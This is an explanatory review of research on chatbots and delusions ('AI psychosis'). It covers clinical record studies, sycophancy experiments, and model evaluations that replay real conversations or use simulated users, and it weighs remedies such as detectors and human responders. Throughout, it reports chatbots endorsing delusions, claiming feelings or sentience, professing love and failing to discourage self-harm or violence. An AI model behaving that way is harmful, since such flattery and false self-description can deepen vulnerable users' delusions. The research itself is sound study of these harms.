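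The 61% figure does not show that chatbots were making healthy people psychotic, because a first episode of psychosis is not the same as a first psychiatric problem. The totals in the table imply that at least five of the 17 first-episode patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before. Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as a first one if the treatment team recorded the chatbot use when the patient first sought care for psychotic symptoms, which can begin long before a person reaches a clinic.

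The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. In 18, it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, it was the object of the delusion. In only three, it was a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One case fit no category. The researchers therefore thought the chatbot had started the illness in at most three of the 17 first episodes.

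No patient fell into the remaining category, "coauthor," in which patient and chatbot develop a harmful story together through repeated exchanges. This is surprising because the category fits many of the Stanford logs very well. The likely reason is that clinicians may note that ChatGPT agreed with a patient but rarely record how a theory grew from one message to the next. If so, some of the cases classed as amplifiers may have been coauthors.

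The middle group in the table gives the rival account some support. These patients had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use, and there were as many of them as there were patients who had become worse through using a chatbot. AI can evidently feature in delusions, as radio and television once did, without a chatbot replying to the patient.

The high share of first episodes in the AI psychosis group also has possible explanations other than special vulnerability. Clinicians tend to take a detailed history when someone first arrives with psychosis, so they may be more likely to ask about chatbots. Patients who have been ill for years have many more notes, so a passing mention of ChatGPT is more likely to appear in them, which puts more long-term patients in the neutral group. We also can't calculate whether first-episode patients face a higher risk without knowing how many of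 the hospital's psychotic patients were in a first episode overall.

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up about 57% of the time the study covers, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Bergson and colleagues connect the excess to the model's known sycophancy, but note that their design can't establish causation. More people were also using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of AI psychosis.

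The study's biggest limit is that patients entered the AI psychosis group only if the raters judged from the notes that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. The study can therefore describe patients for whom clinicians suspected harm, but it can't test whether the suspicion was right. The raters agreed on 86% of the group assignments and 83% of the chatbot's roles, so they read the notes similarly, but the notes could still be wrong.

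### What experiments show about certainty

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of ill people seeking out chatbots, because researchers assign each participant to a chatbot at random. Several teams have tested how agreeable chatbots affect ordinary people, and the results depend heavily on what those chatbots are compared with.

In the number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between the first and third rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with the chatbot that confirmed their guesses and by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with the chatbot that contradicted them and by 56.8 points with the one that gave random examples. The large gaps therefore arose mostly because good evidence made people doubt themselves, while the agreeable chatbot made them only slightly surer. Nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot,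 so we don't know how confidence would have changed without one.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and they also rated themselves as more intelligent, according to Batista and Griffiths. But these chatbots had instructions to be agreeable, and Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

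Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a chatbot designed not to be sycophantic. Because the comparison was between two chatbots, this experiment also does not show what happens to people who use no chatbot.

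Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison group that did not talk to a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to a more sycophantic one, or go straight to their decision.

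The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people's choices away from that leaning by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this moderating effect, but even then it did not push people further in their original direction than having no chat did.

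Confidence rose with the ordinary chatbot, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on matters of preference. An increase that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of confidence to about the 55th. Some of the increase was justified, because accuracy on the questions with a correct answer also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations.

This is the best evidence against the idea that flattery from a chatbot generally drives people toward extremes. Flattery probably didn't have that effect here because the chatbot's advice also contained useful information. The ordinary chatbot's examples in the number puzzle contained very little. A spiral may be closer to the puzzle in this respect. When ChatGPT told Brooks that his formula had broken encryption, the claim was false, so it gave him no useful information to offset the praise.

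*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment in which novices solved problems with a chatbot, is more relevant to how false beliefs persist. More of the participants' wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a highly sycophantic one. The highly sycophantic chatbot could therefore do harm by leaving existing errors uncorrected, even without introducing new ones.

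None of these experiments shows that a chatbot can cause a delusion. The participants were members of the public, the conversations were short, and the beliefs were ones a reasonable person could hold. An average can also hide a rare but serious reaction. If a chatbot made one user in 10,000 delusional, an experiment with 1,500 people would have an 86% chance of including no cases.

### How common are signs of psychosis among users?

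In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the share of users stayed the same while their number rose to 900 million, about 630,000 people would show such signs in a given week.

OpenAI's rate of 0.07% and the Vanderbilt team's rate of 0.013% measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt finding "converges with" OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI counted users whose messages in one week looked like psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years whose doctors had written about a chatbot making their psychosis worse. The Danish rate of possible harm, 38 of nearly 54,000 patients, is also 0.07%, but only by coincidence, because those harms include eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

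Even an accurate count of psychotic users would not show what caused their psychosis. Suppose that 0.3% of ChatGPT's users have schizophrenia, which is roughly the rate in the world population. If about a quarter of them revealed it in their messages in a given week, they would account for OpenAI's figure of 0.07% without the chatbot having harmed anyone. But the 0.07% could also consist entirely of people who were well until they started using ChatGPT.

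A rise in new cases of psychosis as chatbots spread would be a better clue. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients when he read the news reports, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). But clinicians at Vanderbilt began their study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, Psychiatric News reports.

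Clinics could easily miss a real increase in psychosis. The Central Denmark Region has about 1.4 million residents, so at 25 new cases per 100,000 people it would see about 350 a year. If chatbots raised that by 5%, there would be about 18 more cases, which nobody would notice because chance alone typically changes such a count by about 19 from year to year. Among 900 million users, the same 5% increase would mean about 11,000 more cases a year. The lack of a visible surge is good evidence against a very large effect on new psychosis, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that harms thousands of people.

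### Starting, worsening and prolonging

A chatbot could start a delusion, make an existing one worse, or prolong one that would otherwise have faded. The rival account is most convincing on whether chatbots start delusions. Much of the disagreement comes from treating all three possibilities as one question.

The evidence that chatbots start psychotic illness is limited. It consists of individual cases like Ms. A's, in which other causes were present, and three Vanderbilt patients whom raters classed as previously healthy. Press reports describe other people, such as Brooks, with no known history of mental illness, but Pierre and colleagues warn that a careful clinical history might have revealed risk factors that reporters missed.

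Starting a particular false belief is different from starting an illness. Brooks probably would not have concluded on his own that he had broken the world's encryption. He might have come to believe something else that spring, but he had no known delusions before, and he gave this one up soon after Gemini contradicted it. The view that users would have become deluded anyway fits his case poorly, but it fits better for a patient with a long psychotic history whose old fears now include ChatGPT.

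There is more evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions than that they cause new ones. Clinicians in two countries independently described patients whose delusions grew stronger with chatbot use, and "amplifier" was by far the most common role for the chatbot at Vanderbilt. The experiments also show that agreement can raise people's confidence in ordinary beliefs, at least compared with contradiction. The clinical reports and the experiments have different weaknesses, so they are more persuasive together than either is alone, but they still fall short of proof. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or exacerbate psychosis.

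Prolonging a delusion may be just as important, but researchers have barely studied it. To show that chatbots do this, they would need to know how long similar delusions last in people who don't use chatbots, and none of the clinical studies measured that. There is indirect support from *Invisible Saboteurs*, where agreeable chatbots left more errors uncorrected, and from the case report in which chatbot use affected how a patient engaged with treatment. Anything that delays treatment could lengthen an episode, even if the chatbot never strengthens the belief.

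### A study that could tell the accounts apart

Mehta and colleagues are right that it would be unethical to give people at risk of psychosis a chatbot designed to encourage delusions. But researchers could learn much of what such an experiment would show by randomly assigning some people to less exposure.

The first step would be to establish whether the delusions or the chatbot use began earlier. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a joint study with Stanford that aims to address what Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, calls the "chicken and egg" problem. A strong version of this study would recruit people when they first seek help for psychosis, whether or not they blame a chatbot, and ask for their complete logs. One team would interview patients and relatives to date the first symptoms without seeing the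 logs. Another would look for the first delusional messages without knowing those dates. The study would also need heavy chatbot users who stayed well and patients who never used chatbots.

If symptoms usually began before heavy chatbot use, the rival account of how these illnesses start would look much stronger, but chatbots might still have made the illnesses worse.

A randomized trial could test that. The clinicians who reported the case of substance-induced psychosis suggest exploring with patients a "digital safety care plan" that would restrict chatbot access during acute illness. Researchers could offer this plan to a random half of a group of consenting patients, on top of their normal treatment. The other half would get a plan that limits late-night screen use but doesn't mention chatbots, so that any difference would be less likely to come from better sleep or extra attention. Interviewers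 who didn't know which plan a patient had would regularly rate how firmly the patient held the delusion and how preoccupied they were with it.

If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, both groups should recover at about the same speed, though they might talk about different things. Faster recovery in the group without chatbots would be direct evidence that chatbots worsen or prolong delusions. Some patients would ignore the plan they were given, so the researchers should compare patients by that plan, whether or not they followed it. The sickest patients might be the ones who kept chatting, and comparing patients by their actual chatbot use would then make the plan look better than it was.

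Testing whether chatbots start psychosis would take millions of people. A developer could release a safer version to randomly chosen users first and compare their later rates of new psychosis with everyone else's. Nobody would get a riskier product than the one already on the market. But if 25 in 100,000 users became psychotic each year and the safer version prevented a tenth of those cases, a year-long trial would need about six million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they would need users' consent to link accounts to medical records.

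## Do newer chatbots still feed delusions, and what interrupts them?

GPT-4o wrote most of the chatbot messages in the Stanford logs. Researchers have since tested some newer models on real conversations from the logs and on conversations with simulated users. The best of these models endorse delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, but results vary widely between companies, and at least one of the better models performs worse as the conversation gets longer.

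### Replaying real conversations

For *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Moore and colleagues used a replay test, in which they gave a chatbot the opening of a real past conversation and examined its next reply. They cut the logs into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviors from the original codebook, such as endorsing a delusion, they looked for excerpts where the original chatbot showed it especially often. GPT-5.1 rated how clearly each excerpt showed the behavior and how well it made sense on its own, and eight team members reviewed the candidates. The team kept up to 50 excerpts per behavior, for a total of 589 different excerpts from 18 participants.

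Suppose an excerpt contains ten user messages. The tested chatbot replies to the first, and the researchers discard that reply after scoring it. The chatbot then receives the first message, the original chatbot's reply and the user's second message, and writes another reply. By the tenth message, the conversation contains nine replies that the tested chatbot didn't write but that appear to be its own. GPT-5.1 scores every new reply using the instructions from the log study.

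This method keeps the user's real words, but the user can't react to the new replies. It can show whether a chatbot will join a spiral already under way, but not whether the chatbot would have started one or whether a better answer would have changed the user's mind.

### Large differences between models

The table shows how often several models displayed four of the behaviors. Each column uses its own set of excerpts.

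| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
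| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Its published score for "delusional" behavior is still 15.6% because that category also includes claims of sentience, misrepresented abilities and metaphysical themes. Metaphysical themes appeared in 41.1% of its replies to the relevant excerpts and account for about two-thirds of the score.

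GPT-5.4 still spoke as if it had feelings. One user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things." GPT-5.4 agreed that the user had, and said it now felt "what it means to be the one who is reset." Given the same message, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini said it had no feelings in the human sense.

Newer chatbots were not necessarily safer than GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions nearly as often as the replayed GPT-4o, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 endorsed them much more often. Among OpenAI's models, scores for delusional behavior rose from 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

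Giving a model more time to reason before it answered made little difference. For GPT-5.4, the delusional score fell by 2.6 percentage points, within the margin of error. In one case, reasoning led Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B to a bad reply. A user wanted to travel the world asking people to honor their AI's autonomy. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it was "alive" within the story. It then replied that this was the mission it was born for.

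A chatbot that rarely behaves badly can still respond poorly in a crisis. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. Most models handled violence worse than self-harm, as did the chatbots in the original logs. Claude Opus 4.7 discouraged violence in 16.0% of replies to the relevant excerpts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 51.0%. The ideal rate would be below 100%, because some messages in an excerpt may not call for such a response.

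The sycophancy scores also need careful interpretation, because a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety counts as sycophantic. GPT-5.4 gave positive affirmation in 61.7% of replies but ascribed grand significance in only 6.7%, compared with 45.1% for GPT-4o. That drop matters more for delusions than the rate of positive affirmation does.

### Why GPT-4o scored below its own transcripts

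Much of the gap between GPT-4o's delusional score in the replay (50.3%) and the original transcripts' score (86.2%) probably comes from how the team chose the excerpts. Suppose GPT-4o gives a delusional reply half the time in a certain situation. If researchers keep only the cases where it did, all of the original replies will be delusional, but only half of the new ones will be.

Any model would benefit from this effect, so the replayed GPT-4o is a fairer baseline for newer models than the transcripts are. GPT-5.4 reduced delusional behavior by 70.6 percentage points compared with the transcripts, and by 34.7 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6) compared with the replayed GPT-4o. The second reduction is still large, and it persisted when the researchers left out any one participant.

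The replay also differed from how people had used ChatGPT. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, while OpenAI changed the version in ChatGPT several times. Only 64% of the excerpts definitely came from GPT-4o, and for another 26% the model is unknown. The replay left out ChatGPT's memories and its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Moore and colleagues note that their results may therefore underestimate how often some chatbots behave this way in real use. If so, the newer models' scores may also be too low.

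### Adding more of the conversation

The main test uses short excerpts because the team had to remove identifying details by hand. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each excerpt with more of the original conversation before it. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about four percentage points and the rate of romantic and other relationship behaviors by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four. Additional messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on encouraging harm. The chatbot's consistency with its own past replies doesn't fully explain these changes.

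Only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the longer tests use a different mix of excerpts. The researchers addressed this with a second analysis that used the same excerpts at every length. A more basic limit is that they tested only GPT-5.4 this way and added at most 400 messages, while the longest conversation in the logs has 5,067.

### Simulated users

Researchers can watch a whole conversation develop by having a second language model play the user. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) built 30 fictional users from 40 reported cases and ran each one in two versions. In both, the user grew more distressed over 16 turns and finally mentioned self-harm or harming others. In one version, the user also had a delusion, such as a belief that the chatbot was a god.

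GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller downloadable models in 53% to 61%. When the user was distressed but not delusional, the rate was below 6% for all six models.

The weaker models could recognize that the deluded users were in trouble. When the researchers asked the six models to rate the user's distress in the last four turns, the models rated it as at least moderate in 88% or more of the delusional cases. But OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, directed users to help in only 8.3% of its replies at the most dangerous stage, compared with 37.2% when the user had no delusion. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each time a chatbot accepts part of the delusion, it becomes less able to stop going along with it and respond to the danger.

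Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with these simulated users than in *DelusionEval*, where it endorsed delusions in 11.9% of replies. The two tests are scored differently, and *DelusionEval* also has the model continue a conversation that already contains another chatbot's delusional replies, while the simulated users start with an ordinary conversation. A model that would rarely start a spiral may therefore still continue one, for example if a company switches users to a new model mid-conversation.

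Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested a wider range of users, including some with depression, mania, psychosis or obsessive-compulsive disorder. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns each with nine chatbots, and a judge model rated the chatbots' behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Ratings rose as conversations went on. They were highest, and rose fastest, with users vulnerable to psychosis or mania. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

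The researchers call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Reassurance that would help most people may worsen a vulnerable user's particular problem. The simulated user was also told to provoke bad replies, so some of the rise probably came from the user pushing harder.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average rating, 1.02, but it also simulated the user, and another Claude model, Opus 4.5, was the judge. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 for both roles, the rating rose to 1.9. The choice of judge and simulated user can therefore make a large difference, though 1.9 was still better than any other chatbot's original rating. In *DelusionEval*, the judge was an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's newer models did best. Having a judge from the same company could account for some of their lead, but is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 1.2% versus 62.3%.

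Another simulation seems to contradict the finding that newer models are safer. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) created simulated users from the posts of 1,166 Reddit users who frequently wrote in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. They rated the simulated users' language over 34 turns with a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn with GPT-5, and almost as fast with two much smaller models. For simulated users based on people who posted in forums on topics such as cooking and physics, it stayed flat or fell.

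The DelusionScore is a poor measure of delusion, though. The researchers trained it to distinguish posts in the first group of forums from posts in the second. A person who says the world feels unreal, and who knows this is a symptom, could get a high score. The score could rise because a user became more deluded, or because a chatbot asked sensible questions about their symptoms. This weakness could also explain why GPT-5 did no better on this measure than models with 8 billion parameters, even though other tests found large differences between models.

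Simulated users also react to what each chatbot writes, so no two chatbots have exactly the same conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) avoids this problem with a scripted user whose delusions escalate and eventually involve the AI itself.

### The app and the model can behave differently

All these tests used an API, which lets software send messages to a model directly. Most people use an app or website, where the company may add a system prompt, filters and memory. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website. Research assistants copied messages by hand between a simulated user and the website. The study included 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

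GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the website. It also referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5, however, behaved somewhat better through the API. API tests can therefore make a product look more dangerous or safer than it is.

On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5. The two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals came mostly near the beginning, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5 still averaged almost one sycophantic remark per turn. It could also fail to take the user's situation into account. When one simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital while still typing, GPT-5 kept sending encouraging replies.

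Kirgis and colleagues also found that results can quickly become outdated. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good behavior through the API. By early October, the ratio had reversed under the same model name. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, which may explain the change.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its published report on the model's abilities and safety, describes that October update. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and says the update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports that the share of responses following OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Those increases mean that responses breaking the rules fell by 89%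 and 94%, so these results apparently come from different tests than the 65% to 80% figure.

Later cards describe further progress, but mostly on measures broader than delusions. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on mental health and emotional reliance. In August 2026, OpenAI's card for an update to GPT-5.6 included the company's own mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. OpenAI says in its overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when danger emerges from the wider context instead of an explicit request. That ability is important for recognizing a spiral, but it isn't a measurement of delusions.

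Anthropic's results have been less steady. Claude Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on its website. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it describes mixed safety results overall and again says that the system prompt helped. Changes to the website's system prompt protect people who use the website, but may not protect people who use the same model through another company's app.

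These summaries cover more than delusions. The mental health chapter in one of Anthropic's cards has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on delusions. A good overall wellbeing score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model responds to a user who thinks it is alive.

### Should chatbots stop saying "I love you"?

The earliest way to interrupt a spiral is to change what the chatbot says about itself. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not misrepresent their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. They recommend this because all 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person and received messages that misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

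This remedy is plausible, but it has little direct evidence. Nobody has tested whether people develop fewer delusions with a chatbot that never makes such claims, and the log study has no comparison group of unharmed users.

There is a reasonable case for allowing some of this. Novelists need characters who declare love or claim to be conscious machines, and many adults enjoy romantic roleplay and know it isn't real. Moore and colleagues mention easily available social support as a possible benefit of chatbots, and the Danish study of psychiatric records found patients who used chatbots to ease loneliness. A ban on platonic affection would be especially hard to apply, because it can look much like ordinary friendliness. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company brought GPT-4o back.

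A narrower rule could let a chatbot write a character's lines but not speak as that character itself. When a user in *DelusionEval* wrote a love scene addressed to the chatbot, GPT-5.4 answered as the lover. GPT-5.4 Mini called the text beautiful, offered to continue it "in the same voice," and wrote a passage for the user to keep or change, without presenting itself as someone in love. The rule wouldn't satisfy people who want a companion. A companion app could instead let adults choose a romantic character but require it to answer truthfully when asked whether it is conscious.

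Companies have adopted parts of the recommendation. OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety risk and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The US Congress held five hearings in 2025 that covered chatbots' mental health risks, Moore and colleagues report, and 42 states demanded safeguards that December. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that don't prohibit companion chatbots from professing love to adults, but do require them to have a procedure for suicidal messages and, in some circumstances, to tell users that they aren't human.

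### Detecting a spiral while it grows

A useful detector has to look at how a conversation changes, because a spiral can't be identified from a single message such as "yes, keep going." Moore and colleagues suggest using their codes to flag long runs of romantic messages or claims of sentience. The software could then alert someone or privately instruct the chatbot to respond more carefully.

Some evidence supports the second approach. Aquilina and colleagues tried several ways of preparing the four weaker models before each reply. Asking a model to assess the user's distress made harmful replies less common, but the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. The only method that significantly reduced confirmation of delusions had the model first assess whether the user had a delusional belief and then write itself advice on how to respond. Shimgekar and colleagues found that simply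 giving the chatbot the user's latest DelusionScore made the score fall instead of rise. Given what that score measures, the chatbot may have calmed the user or may just have changed the subject.

False alarms are a serious problem for detectors because spirals are rare. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 630,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 567,000 people correctly and 9 million incorrectly, so only about 6% of the flags would be right.

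Current detectors can be much worse than that. In tests by Aquilina and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of real delusions. Fiction would add more mistakes, since a detector that misreads one line of a novel is likely to misread the lines that follow.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the chatbot only becomes a little more careful about facts, a novelist's story may lose some atmosphere. If the company locks an account or calls the police, the harm could be severe. Companies could use a sensitive detector to adjust replies but require much stronger evidence before a person reads the chat.

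Even a silent detector creates a record of someone's possible mental illness. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that others could misuse such records, for example to target advertising at vulnerable people. They say companies should get users' consent and tell them clearly what is being inferred. A company could reduce the risk by calculating the score during the conversation and deleting it afterward, but it would then have no warning of a spiral that spans several chats.

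### Correcting one reply, or starting again

A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, so correcting a bad reply might improve the rest of the conversation. To test this, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that the judge had rated 7 or higher with a calmer one, let the conversation continue, and compared it with a version that kept the bad reply.

The calmer reply improved the chatbot's next answer, and a difference remained over the following five turns, with no significant fading. This is better evidence than the patterns in the Stanford logs because the researchers changed one message and kept everything before it the same. But the average difference over those five turns was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a chatbot would probably have to keep correcting itself.

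The researchers suggest software that checks each reply and rewrites dangerous ones before the user sees them. This could work without anyone reading the chat, but every check takes time and computing power, and mistaken rewrites would make some harmless replies worse. The software would also come too late for a user who has already received many dangerous replies. In that case, the chatbot has to contradict what it said before.

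Anthropic tests for this ability by asking Claude to continue real conversations that went wrong with older models. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button. The company compares the task to "steering a ship that's already moving," because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

Starting a fresh conversation removes those replies. The results for GPT-5.4 suggest this would help, since the model behaved better when given less of the old conversation. A company could suggest a new chat after a certain number of messages, without judging anyone's mental state. People working on a long document would find this annoying, and someone who believes a partner exists in the old chat might refuse.

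A new chat also has to start without material from earlier ones, but some products carry over memories or summaries. Aquilina and colleagues found that asking a model to summarize the conversation before replying made it less likely to direct the user to help. They suspect the summary repeated the delusion. Users can also bring back the chatbot's old character themselves, and one Stanford participant did so by pasting a ritual message into each new chat. No one has yet tested whether new chats help people out of spirals.

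### Bringing a person into the chat

Crisis-line numbers alone may not be enough, so Moore and colleagues suggest exploring an alternative in which trained responders review flagged conversations and join the chat. The user wouldn't have to make a call, and the responder could see what the chatbot had written.

The researchers report no trial of this idea, and it would need a large staff. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users discuss possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. That would be 1.35 million of 900 million users. If a responder spent 20 minutes with each, the work would take about 11,000 full-time staff, not counting false alarms or users with delusions who weren't suicidal.

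It would also mean that a stranger reads some of the most private things a person has ever written. This could backfire badly for people with persecutory delusions, because someone who believes an AI company is watching them would learn that an employee had indeed been reading their messages. The company could reduce this danger by asking users, while they are well, whether a responder may join or whom they would like it to contact. But people who don't expect to become ill may not sign up.

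Better data could help researchers judge which of these remedies is worth adopting. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymized records of harmful incidents, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, and to publish their safety experiments whatever the results. Records of conversations that nearly became spirals could show what a chatbot wrote just before a user began to doubt a delusion, which the overall estimates and test scores that OpenAI has published can't show.
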